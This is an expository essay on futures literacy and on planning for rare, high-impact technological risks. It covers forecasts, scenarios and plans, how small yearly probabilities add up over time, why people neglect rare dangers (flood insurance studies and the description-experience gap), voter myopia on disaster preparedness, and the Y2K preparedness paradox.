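# Futures literacy: planning for long-term and low-probability technological risks

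## What futures literacy means and the ideas planning rests on

Futures literacy is the ability to decide why and how to imagine the future, and to notice the assumptions one makes in doing so. The term comes from futures studies, the academic field concerned with forecasting, scenarios and long-range planning. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has been its main promoter. Many people now use the term more broadly to mean the ability to plan for distant or unlikely events. This broader ability matters most for technological risks with little track record, such as a power failure lasting weeks or an accident with advanced AI, because nobody can learn to handle them by practising on real events. The ability depends on some vocabulary about risk and one short formula.

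### The narrow sense and the wide one

The usual starting point is *Transforming the Future* (Miller, 2018), a UNESCO book by Riel Miller, the economist who then ran the agency's futures literacy work. It describes a futures literate person as someone who can decide why and how to use imagination "to introduce the non-existent future into the present". Nobody can observe the future because it does not exist yet, but people anticipate it, and their picture of it affects what they do now. Someone who takes an umbrella, for example, is acting on a picture of rain. Every such picture rests on what Miller calls anticipatory assumptions, which most people never examine.

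In early 2014, participants at a UNESCO workshop in Freetown, Sierra Leone, imagined how young people there would become adults in the future. They started from the ordinary picture of growing up, in which the young catch up with today's adults, and were surprised to find that it fitted their community badly after a civil war. By the end they were questioning the words "youth" and "adult". This is the skill Miller means by futures literacy. His account describes how people's thinking and talk changed during the workshop, but it doesn't show whether anyone later made different decisions.

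Miller separates two uses of imagination. In "anticipation for the future", people picture a goal or a threat and then plan or prepare for it. In "anticipation for emergence", they picture a future that nobody expects or particularly wants, use it to re-examine the present, and then discard it. He thinks planning and preparing have a near monopoly on how people imagine the future, and that this narrows what they notice. He says futures literacy is not prescience, perfect planning or picking the winning horse every time. In *Redefining futures literacy with Riel Miller* (Isaacs, 2025), a conversation with Candice Chow, who directs the Foresight Lab at McMaster University's DeGroote business school, he still distinguishes futures literacy from "future-proofing planning". He also distinguishes it from scanning the horizon for threats, since a lookout in a crow's nest already has an idea of what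 to look for.

Miller's earlier essay *Futures Literacy* (2011), written for the Singapore civil service's journal, Ethos, sorts futures into three kinds. Contingency futures come from outside, like an earthquake or a lottery win, and people prepare for them with simulations and emergency drills. Optimisation futures are the ones people try to bring about, as a farmer does by sowing. Exploratory futures involve novelty that makes the existing plan irrelevant: Toyota may plan car production better than GM, but the decline of the car would make both companies' plans useless. Disaster planning is work on contingency futures, and Miller wrote that humans "have become fairly good" at it. That seems fair for frequent emergencies such as house fires, but it is too generous for rare ones. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on rare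 disasters, found that governments increasingly put such events on their official lists but have done little to include them in training and preparedness.

The term "futures literacy" is older than Miller's use of it, though writers often credit him with it. Gidley, Bateman and Smith (2004), in *Futures in Education*, a monograph from the Australian Foresight Institute, used it for the language, concepts and tools that schoolchildren need to think about the future. They objected that most school curricula constantly mentioned the future but took it for granted. The early papers of his own that Miller cites for the term date from December 2006 and May 2007. His interest in the problem began earlier. He told Koch (2018), in *To Think About the Future in a Changing World*, that in 1988 he ran an exercise on the future of Ontario's community colleges and noticed how hard people found it to think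 explicitly about the future. He chose the word "literacy" because he sees the capacity as one that people can learn, like reading and writing, which schools once spread through whole populations. UNESCO's project began in late 2012 and has relied on workshops called Futures Literacy Laboratories.

Others have since broadened the term. The University of Turku's *Futures Literacy* includes understanding how present decisions affect the future, which makes planning central again. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Futures Literacy* includes both planning and improvisation. *Futures literacy and the diversity of the future* (2021) adds awareness of where different approaches to the future come from and whose power supports them.

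The sharpest criticism is in *The future is open but not empty* (2021), which points out that futures literacy has no indicators and no scale, so nobody can strictly say who has it. The article also objects that Miller recognises only what people learn in UNESCO's laboratories, when any decent foresight workshop might teach the same skill. This objection is a little unfair, since Miller told Koch that the laboratories were "certainly not the only way" to learn it. The criticism about measurement is reasonable. Gutarra Romero, of the Universidad Continental in Peru, has proposed six dimensions that testers could assess separately, including judging scenarios and making decisions under uncertainty. Such a scale would fit the wide sense of the term quite well, but it would not show whether people who score highly go on to prepare better.

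The wide sense of futures literacy is the useful one for planning, together with the narrow sense's habit of asking what assumptions a picture of the future depends on. For example, a planner who relies on reaching staff by phone in an emergency is assuming that the phone masts will work.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A long failure of the power grid shows the difference between three things that people regularly confuse.

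A *forecast* is a statement of how likely something is to happen by a given date. An invented example is a 3% chance that, before the end of 2036, a region of more than five million people will lose mains electricity for at least ten days. The wording has to be this precise so that people can check later whether the event happened. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 3% was a good estimate, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts.

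A *scenario* is a description of a possible course of events, which planners use to test plans rather than to predict the future. In one scenario, a cold spell settles in January. Demand for heating climbs, gas wells and pipes freeze, and gas-fired power stations run short of fuel. Some of the equipment that moves the gas runs on electricity, so the power shortage reduces the gas supply further. By the second day, water pressure is falling because the pumps have stopped. Hospitals switch to diesel generators, then discover that the local filling stations cannot pump diesel without power. These events are plausible. McMillan and colleagues describe research on how failures pass between electricity, gas and water systems, and they list the Texas freeze of 2021 among the weather events that set off further crises. The scenario is useful if a hospital manager learns from it that the diesel supply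 depends on filling stations having power, even if nobody believes that this exact sequence will occur.

A *plan* is a set of decisions about who will do what, with which resources, and when. For example, a plan might have a hospital store ten days of diesel on site, a grid operator practise restarting the network from a complete shutdown, and a city open heated buildings as soon as the operator's spare capacity drops below an agreed level. A drop below that level is a *trigger*, an observable sign agreed in advance that starts an action or a review.

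Confusing forecasts, scenarios and plans causes problems. People who hear a scenario as a forecast either dismiss it ("that will never happen") or believe it because it is vivid. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable, since all the details must come true together. A forecast protects nobody without a plan, and a plan that fits only one scenario may fail in others. A *robust plan* does acceptably well across many futures, though it may not be the best for any of them. Stored diesel can be part of such a plan because it helps in a power outage whether the cause is ice, a cyberattack or a solar storm.

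### Rare events and unknown odds

A grid failure of that length is a *high-impact, low-probability event*, a rare event that would cause extreme harm and has little or no recent precedent. McMillan and colleagues use a fuller definition from a research project called AGILE, which checked it with nearly 40 senior experts. Under that definition, the events are uncertain in both likelihood and effects, and they tend to come as a surprise. Analysts should measure the harm by the disruption to critical services and social functions, relative to the place it hits. Many such events are new combinations of familiar hazards. During the 2020 Michigan floods, for instance, evacuation conflicted with pandemic public health rules.

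The review sets no numerical threshold for how rare or harmful an event must be, because the field has not agreed on one. Terminology also varied so much that, after screening 3,503 papers down to 588, the reviewers changed method and let specialists choose and add papers for each topic. The resulting 109 papers are an expert guide to the field, but a poor basis for estimating how many researchers hold each view.

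Part of the definition is that these events often fall below the level of risk at which organisations will spend money on prevention, and that the lack of preparation then makes the damage worse. McMillan and colleagues observe that comparable hazards stay minor in some places and become disasters in others. Whether an event is "high-impact" therefore depends on the place it strikes as well as on the hazard. If planners list only the kinds of event that have done great harm before, their list will partly reflect past failures to prepare.

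The textbook way to decide how much to spend on a risk starts from *expected loss*, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $10 million a year, and so does a 50% yearly chance of losing $20 million. McMillan and colleagues object to treating such risks as equal, because the rare event can do far more severe damage and its probability and size are far less certain. A city can pay for a $20 million storm out of its ordinary budget.

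The calculation also needs a probability. The odds in roulette are known, and insurers can estimate the odds of a house fire because they have many past cases and the causes change slowly. Under *deep uncertainty*, the people concerned do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. If one expert puts the yearly chance of the $10 billion loss at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is anywhere between $1 million and $100 million a year, and averaging the two estimates hides a disagreement that planners need to see. Counting past cases works only while the process behind them stays roughly the same. Miller, following the economist Douglass North, complained in the Ethos essay that most models used in policy assume such stability. New technologies break that assumption almost by definition, so their worst risks are usually closer to deep uncertainty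 than to known odds.

Dangers also differ in how they arrive. An earthquake leaves no time to decide what to do. A slow-building danger leaves plenty of time but no deadline for acting. For example, transformers age while the towns they serve come to depend on electricity for heating, phones and payments. Slow and sudden dangers are often the same danger at different stages. McMillan and colleagues describe cascading disasters as accumulation followed by release, in which weakness builds up at certain points in a network until a shock sets it off. Triggers for action suit the slow stage, since anything that will help in the sudden stage has to be in place before it begins.

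Writers on risk call a surprise that nobody could have seen coming a "black swan", and a large, visible danger that people neglect a "grey rhino". McMillan and colleagues also borrow the name "Schrödinger's Ostrich" for risk managers' tendency to ignore serious risks that they accept as possible in theory. Unforeseen and neglected dangers need very different remedies. The best defence against the unforeseen is a general ability to keep essential services running, or restore them quickly, whatever the cause. Imagination of the kind Miller teaches may help too. It does very little against a danger that has been known for years, because somebody still has to decide to pay for protection.

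### How small yearly chances add up

People wave away a 1% yearly chance more easily than they should, because the year is the wrong unit for a power station or a human life. The conversion is short. If an event has probability *p* of happening in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. Whatever remains is the chance that the event happens at least once:

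1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99^30), roughly the length of a mortgage. At 0.1% a year, the chance over 80 years, roughly a lifetime, is about 8% (1 − 0.999^80). A "hundred-year flood", with a 1% chance each year, has about a 63% chance of occurring in a given century, so more than a third of centuries would pass without one. With ten unrelated dangers, each with a 0.1% yearly chance, the chance of at least one occurring over 80 years is about 55%, even though each is unlikely on its own.

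The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that the years are independent, so what happens in one year does not change the odds in the next. Real hazards often violate both assumptions. If the yearly chance is 1% for ten years, 2% for the next ten and 4% for the ten after that, the 30-year figure is about 51%, compared with 26% for a constant 1% chance. One failure can also make another more likely, by leaving equipment damaged, or less likely, by frightening people into making repairs.

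Not knowing *p* causes a subtler problem. Suppose a planner gives even odds to two views: that the event is impossible, and that it has a 2% yearly chance. The average yearly chance is 1%, which would give a 30-year chance of about 26% under the formula. The planner's actual 30-year chance is about 23%, half of the 45% that the 2% view implies. The formula assumes that the years are independent, but for this planner each year without the event is slight evidence that it is impossible. Under deep uncertainty, it is better to run the formula for each serious estimate and show the whole range.

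### The order of the work

Planning for rare events has six steps, taken in roughly this order. Planners first list what could go wrong, including losses described without a cause, such as "no mains power for ten days", to leave room for causes nobody has thought of. They then estimate how likely and how bad each item is, giving a range where experts disagree. Next, they imagine how the worst items would unfold, because a probability alone would not lead them to consider practical details such as whether filling stations would work. Only then can they choose sensibly what to pay for and which triggers to set. Finally, they rehearse the plan and maintain it.

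In practice, planners return to earlier steps when a scenario reveals a danger missing from the list, or a rehearsal reveals that the person with the key to the fuel store lives across the river. Maintenance comes last and continues indefinitely. For example, untreated diesel can start to degrade within about a year, so someone has to be responsible for replacing it.

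## Why people neglect a rare danger until it strikes

Most people learn about danger from what happens to them, and a rare danger usually hasn't happened to them yet. Psychologists measure this effect by presenting the same gamble in two ways. People who read the odds of a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who discover the odds by trying the gamble tend to choose as if it were less likely. This difference is called the *description-experience gap*.

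### Learning from too few tries

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) was one of three early studies that established the gap. In it, 100 students at the Technion in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles for small sums of money. Half read the payoffs and odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each press drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing which gamble to play for money.

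One of the six problems resembled the decision to insure. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

The students with buttons made a median of only 15 presses per problem, about seven on each button, and a 10% event has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied chose to risk it, compared with only six of the other 13.

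Small samples tend to contain too few rare events even when the draws are fair. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some outcome. They should see it twice on average, but Hertwig and colleagues calculated that 392 of them would see it once or never, while 323 would see it three times or more. Recent draws also seemed to count for more. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%.

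A hundred students is a small sample, and later work has found a smaller effect. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and 7.5 when both were risky. Buying insurance is close to choosing a safe option, so the 20-point figure is probably the better guide to insurance decisions.

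Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. People who could choose when to stop took a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of trials they missed at least one possible outcome. Wulff and colleagues also checked six problems using only trials in which people's draws had roughly matched the true odds. A gap remained in five of them, and its cause is unsettled. Among published analyses of how people weigh rare events they have seen, 12 found that people give them too little weight and 14 found that they give them too much.

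### Twenty quiet years

Outside the laboratory, each year corresponds to one button press. Someone who lives for 20 years with a danger that has a 2% chance of striking each year has a 67% chance of never seeing it strike (0.98^20). If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the figure is 98%. In the first five years of a technology's use, a danger with a 2% yearly chance has a 90% chance of not striking at all.

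Some people will worry too much for the same reason. About 27% of those living with the 2% yearly danger will see it exactly once in 20 years, which looks like a 5% yearly chance. Nobody's 20-year record can show 2%, because the share of years in which the danger strikes must be a multiple of 5%. Most people who judge by their own record will still be too calm.

People learn less from their neighbours about a danger that strikes them all at once. A thousand households can pool a thousand separate experiences of burglary, but if they all live in the same valley, they have been through the same 20 years of floods, which amount to roughly one sample. The same applies to customers on the same power grid or companies that depend on the same software.

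### What a flood does to insurance sales

American homeowners face a real version of the laboratory choice every year. Ordinary home insurance excludes flooding, so homeowners must decide whether to buy a separate policy from a federal programme. The programme's prices hardly change when a community floods, and public maps show which land is at risk. Most communities also have decades of flood records, so one more flood adds little information.

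*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) compares the number of flood insurance policies per person in each community before and after floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. The most detailed data cover 1990 to 2007. Gallagher measured each community against its own level in the year before the flood and adjusted for changes affecting its whole state. The method assumes that the year in which a community floods is random, given its geography.

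Take-up of flood insurance was flat before a flood, rose 8% in the year of the flood, and peaked the year after at 9% above its starting level. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. The percentages are relative to existing policies, so a town with 100 insured households would gain about nine more at the peak. The increase was modest, and most people without insurance still didn't buy it.

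Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area reacted about a third as strongly as flooded communities did. They reacted the same way whether the flooded place was near or far, and whether or not its flood history resembled their own. This suggests that the news reminded people of floods in general, but that they learned little from it about their own risk.

Gallagher found that people who gave equal weight to every flood since 1958 would have reacted less to a new flood, and calmed down more slowly, than people actually did. Two other models fit the data better. In one, people give less weight to older floods. In the other, nobody forgets a flood, but people move house and newcomers count only the floods since they arrived. The evidence on moving is mixed. Insurance take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but it did not jump more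 after a flood in counties with many newcomers.

Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found a much more lasting response to Hurricane Sandy, which flooded New York in October 2012. They separated the official flood zone, where the yearly chance of flooding is at least 1%, from the land around it. Their working paper, *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (2024), gives the detailed figures. Within 250 metres outside the zone, 32% of houses flooded. Before the storm, neighbourhoods mostly in this band had about 26 flood insurance policies per 100 houses. Take-up there rose by 17 percentage points in 2013 and stayed close to that level through 2021, when the data ended. They describe the rise as lasting "a decade or more", although they observed only nine years of it.

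Inside the zone, insurance take-up jumped even more but was back to normal after three years. Between 50% and 70% of the increase came from a special group policy that flooded homeowners had to keep for three years in exchange for disaster aid. When these policies ended, most owners went without insurance instead of paying much more for an ordinary policy. Some of what looks like forgetting therefore happens because a legal requirement has ended, as Carolyn Kousky, an economist who studies disaster insurance, had already argued in 2017.

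The aid rule cannot explain everything Gallagher found, because the dry communities in the same television markets had no flood aid to claim. The rule also lasts for three years, and the effect he found lasted longer. Experience may have a more lasting effect when people learn something new from it. Residents just outside the line on the map may have thought they were safe until the water came in. But they could also buy cheap policies and may have kept renewing them out of habit. Evidence from one storm in one city isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

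### Six biases and a threshold

Meyer and Kunreuther (2017), in *The Ostrich Paradox*, sort the mistakes behind poor preparation into six biases. Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther ran a research centre on risk at the Wharton School in Philadelphia, and floods are one of their main examples:

- Myopia is planning over too short a period. A homeowner compares the full cost of flood-proofing with the benefit over the next year or two.
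- Amnesia is forgetting the lessons of past disasters too quickly, and letting a policy lapse as the memory fades.
- Optimism is underestimating the chance that the harm will happen to oneself, which makes protection look overpriced.
- Inertia is keeping things as they are when the benefit of changing them is uncertain. For most households, this means doing nothing.
- Simplification is attending to only a few of the relevant facts, such as the price of a policy but not the likely damage.
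- Herding is copying other people, for example by going without insurance because the neighbours do.

This list of biases is a useful checklist but a weak explanation, because most of them predict that people will fail to buy protection, so a low rate of insurance doesn't show which one is responsible. Gallagher's declining curve looks like amnesia, but newcomers could also produce it. Inertia can also keep people insured once they have a policy, and herding can spread insurance where most neighbours already have it. Meyer and Kunreuther use these effects in their remedies, such as policies that renew automatically.

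They also sensibly suggest quoting risks over longer periods to counter myopia and optimism. But in their 2018 brief on the book, they convert a 1% yearly chance into a "greater than 1-in-4" chance over 25 years, when the correct figure is 22%.

At the extreme, people simplify by treating any probability below some level, their *threshold of concern*, as zero. Below it, the size of the harm stops mattering, because any harm multiplied by a probability of zero gives an expected loss of zero.

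*Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks* (Botzen, Thepaut and Banerjee, 2025), a research review, describes an experiment in which Peter Robinson and Wouter Botzen gave homeowners in the Netherlands choices about flood insurance. The homeowners generally gave very low flood probabilities too little weight. A threshold of concern, the probability below which people disregard a risk, helped to explain why. Homeowners who expected to regret an uninsured loss neglected the low probabilities less.

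These homeowners had been told the odds, so by the usual rule they should have given the rare flood too much weight. In a Swiss study covered by the same review, people who knew the odds did so. People may therefore not take a small probability seriously even when it is stated clearly.

Everyone needs some threshold of probability below which they ignore a risk, since nobody has time to think about every one-in-a-million danger. But whether a risk passes that threshold can depend on how it is stated. A 1% yearly chance may fall below the threshold, while the same risk stated over 30 years would easily pass it.

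Berger, Brown and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Five Neglects* that people are most likely to ignore the size of the harm with "virgin risks", which they have neither experienced nor thought much about, such as an asteroid strike. The worst risks from new technologies are usually virgin risks, so people may ignore them even when told how large the harm would be.

### Overreaction and other evidence against the account

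People do not always neglect rare dangers. Berger and colleagues describe an experiment by Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser, who asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students faced a risk of 1 in 100,000 and others 1 in 1,000,000. When the description was unemotional, students would pay more to remove the larger risk. When it gave gruesome details of the death, they would pay about the same to remove either.

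One frightening example can decide where money goes. Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, was built over a chemical waste dump. After chemicals seeped into homes in the 1970s, public alarm pushed the federal government to move the residents and spend heavily on cleaning up toxic sites. Berger and colleagues say there is no conclusive evidence of lasting harm to residents' health, and that the money could have reduced risk far more elsewhere. But they were writing decades later, and officials at the time could not be so sure.

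Overreaction fits the small-sample explanation much better than the idea that people have a fixed tendency to ignore rare events, because a single event in a short record makes a danger look more common than it is.

Laboratory results are also mixed for people who have plenty of experience. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, represented gambles as decks of cards. When participants turned over every card, so that what they saw matched the true odds exactly, they gave rare events too much weight, as people do with written odds. Of the four possible causes the researchers tested, only biased samples by themselves produced a clear difference in choices.

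Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, found that people neglected a rare loss even when they had ample chance to learn its odds. Their 250 participants made 288 choices each and saw the result of both options every time. One group chose between losing 4 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 40. In the second half of the experiment, they took the gamble 79% of the time. The rare loss was also the worst outcome available, which reduced the neglect somewhat but did not remove it.

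The two experiments used very different tasks, so it is hard to say which is closer to real life, and both had small stakes. Their results conflict over people who have seen the rare event several times. But most people facing a rare disaster have never seen one, and a short, uneventful record is enough to explain why they neglect the danger.

Going without protection can also be reasonable. According to Gallagher, most homeowners pay 30–40% more for flood insurance than their expected damage. If a house has a 1% yearly chance of $100,000 in damage, the expected loss is $1,000 a year and the premium would be $1,300 to $1,400. A family that would be ruined by the loss should find the insurance worth buying, but someone with ample savings might reasonably go without it.

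People who expect the government to pay for repairs have another reason to refuse insurance, since it would cover what they expect to get free. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) describe federal disaster aid as quite limited and not consistently available. If so, these people are reasoning sensibly from a mistaken belief about aid, and that belief needs correcting.

Careful calculation doesn't explain every uninsured household, though. In Gallagher's data, people rushed to buy insurance after a flood, even though neither the price nor the long-run odds had changed much. A household with good reasons to refuse insurance before the flood would usually have had the same reasons afterwards, so the rush suggests that at least some people had not thought the decision through.

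### How to recognise each error

Someone who has good reasons for refusing protection can usually state the odds of the danger, what the protection costs and who would pay for the damage. The signs below suggest that the refusal comes from one of the errors instead.

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Small sample | "I've been here 20 years and it's never happened", with no older records and no cases from elsewhere |
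| Threshold of concern | People call the chance "negligible" without giving a number, and would do so even if the harm were ten times larger |
| Myopia | A budget sets the full cost of protection against one year of benefit |
| Amnesia | Protection bought after the last disaster has lapsed, and nobody decided to end it |
| Optimism | People accept the odds for everyone else but assume that their own site is an exception, without having checked |
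| Inertia | Nobody can say who chose the present arrangement, or why |
| Simplification | The discussion covers how likely the event is but not how long the damage would last or who would suffer it |
| Herding | The main argument is that no other company or household does it |
| Overreaction | A vivid recent case dominates the discussion, and the proposed spending would be the same if the danger were a tenth as likely |

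## Why governments and organisations wait for a crisis

Governments and large companies ought to be better than households at preparing for rare dangers, because they can pay people to study old records and disasters elsewhere instead of relying on recent local experience. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the United States government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. Researchers have mostly sought the explanation in how voters behave.

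### What voters reward

The spending figures come from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For almost every American county, Healy and Malhotra matched the vote with disaster damage and federal spending over the previous three years. Relief spending was mostly payments to people, such as farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county that always votes for the same party does not distort the result.

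Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Relief that paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris, also had no detectable effect, so voters seem to have rewarded only the money that individuals received directly. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) reports a similar pattern in France, where prevention plans reduced the damage that disasters did to town budgets but won mayors no votes.

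Healy and Malhotra also produced a much-quoted estimate that $1 of preparedness saves about $15 in future damage. They estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending $670 million per two cycles, so an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar. They then assumed that the projects would keep preventing damage in later cycles while losing 6% of their value each year, and discounted future savings at 4% a year, which brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

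The margin of error in the first step alone means that figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even at $3 the spending would be well worth it. The figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next project in line would probably do less good. But the estimate counts only damage to property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved.

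Politicians have some reason to fear disasters. Choi, Noy and Sedai found in *Natural Disasters and Electoral Consequences* that severe disasters reduced the incumbent party's share of the vote in presidential elections from 1996 to 2020. But a disaster with a 1% yearly chance has only about a 4% chance of striking during a four-year term. A president who funds preparations for it will probably leave office before anyone benefits.

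### The case that voters want prevention

Election results show which spending gained votes, but not what voters would like. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), 69% said the government should prioritise prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A separate survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention.

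The respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to increase spending on prevention or relief, while others had refused to increase it. Raising prevention spending improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did. Before the survey had mentioned either idea, 30% of respondents wrote about prevention and 33% about relief.

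To check whether people meant what they said, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures to prevent natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of the 11 that legislatures had referred to them at general elections, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, and some of the votes followed a disaster. This suggests that voters approve prevention measures about as often as other measures.

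The surveys probably overstate support for prevention a little. They defined it as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which makes success sound certain, whereas a real levee may fail or never face a flood. But an earlier survey with more neutral wording also found substantial support. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness.

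Bechtel and Mannino stress that the public wants less than half of disaster spending to go to preparedness. Gilens and colleagues see the same number as support for preparedness, which is the better reading because the federal government was spending about thirty times as much on relief. In a further experiment, people who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness $5–6 million more than people who had not. Having lived through a disaster made no clear difference, although floods do lead people to buy insurance for themselves.

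Politicians may not know that the public supports disaster preparedness. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. The state legislators in the study said they were less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the legislators also wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

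### How both findings can be true

Voters can reward prevention only if they know about it. In a survey, the researcher tells them that the governor spent money on it. In an ordinary election, they may never find out, because work on a drainage channel rarely makes the news, whereas people who receive a relief cheque can see who sent it. People can therefore favour prevention when asked about it, yet not vote on that basis.

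The mistake can sustain itself. Officials who think voters don't care about prevention have little reason to publicise it, so voters don't hear about it and don't reward it. The next election results then seem to confirm the officials' belief.

Healy and Malhotra's other tests only partly support this account. Voters ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main cause. They also failed to reward the largest projects, which should be easier to notice. But the data did not include news coverage, and an expensive project can still go unnoticed.

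One federal programme, Project Impact, made prevention highly visible. In the late 1990s, it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote share shifted 1.9% more in the party's favour in these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways.

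Publicity may not be enough, either. California temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire, a benefit people could feel directly, but *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* reports no overall gain for incumbents, and only modest gains where insurance had previously been less of a problem. People may also sincerely favour prevention but vote on other issues, such as the economy. The evidence does not yet show how much of the gap comes from voters not knowing and how much from voters not caring enough.

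### The preparedness paradox and the Year 2000 problem

Successful preparation looks wasted, even when it is well publicised, because it prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. This is called the *preparedness paradox*, and the usual example is the Year 2000 problem (Y2K).

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a 1999 report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, they expected the systems to be replaced long before the century ended. Many stayed in use, and without repair they would have read "00" as 1900. A program calculating someone's age or the interest on a loan could then give a badly wrong answer or stop.

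Programmers went through old code and either lengthened the year to four digits or added a rule that treated low numbers as belonging to the 2000s. If the fault was in a device's hardware, the only solution was to replace the device, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* explains. The work grew as people looked more closely. The telecoms company AT&T raised its cost estimate from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's went from $8 million to $30 million. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* puts the total cost at about $100 billion in the United States and $300–500 billion worldwide.

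When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin makes a more careful criticism. He accepts that the bug existed but argues that most of the spending was unproductive or misdirected. The main evidence is that places that did much less to prepare, including Russia and South Korea, had little more trouble than those that did a lot.

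Defenders of the Y2K work have some good answers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) pointed out that Russia and many developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Countries that started late could also use software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers. Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

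Some failures did harm. In Sheffield, England, a fault that nobody had caught beforehand made a hospital computer miscalculate the ages of pregnant women for months. More than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

We would expect a quiet New Year's Day whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small all along, so it is very weak evidence for either explanation. Better evidence would come from comparing organisations that repaired their equipment in advance with similar organisations that waited for similar equipment to break, but almost nobody collected it. Quiggin complains in *Y2K*, a later reflection, that there was hardly any serious research on the size of the threat or on the costs and benefits of different responses. Slate notes that the Senate committee's final report avoided any deep inquiry into whether the money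 was well spent.

People disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A bank that found faults in its payment software had good reason to fix them, but the case for repairing every office computer was much weaker. Waiting for a failure is sensible when the failure does little damage and is easy to reverse. The core repairs were probably necessary and a good deal of the rest was probably waste, but without comparisons nobody can reliably estimate the size of either part.

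Planners can partly avoid this paradox by collecting evidence before the danger arrives. Y2K teams could set a test machine's clock forward to 2000 and see what broke. A record of those faults, with the likely cost of each, would have justified the repairs even if little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

### When the costs and the warnings go to the wrong people

Preparation also suffers when one budget pays for it and another benefits. Suppose a water company could spend $10 million on generators that would prevent an expected $4 million in damage to its own equipment and $16 million in losses to local hospitals and businesses. The town would gain overall, but the company would lose $6 million, so its finance director would be right to refuse unless someone else contributed or a regulator required the generators.

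Costs and benefits can also fall on different budgets because they come at different times. The programmers who shortened the year to two digits saved memory for their employers, and managers paid for the repairs decades later. On Healy and Malhotra's assumptions, about two-thirds of the $15 benefit comes after the first four-year cycle, when the officials who approved the spending may have left.

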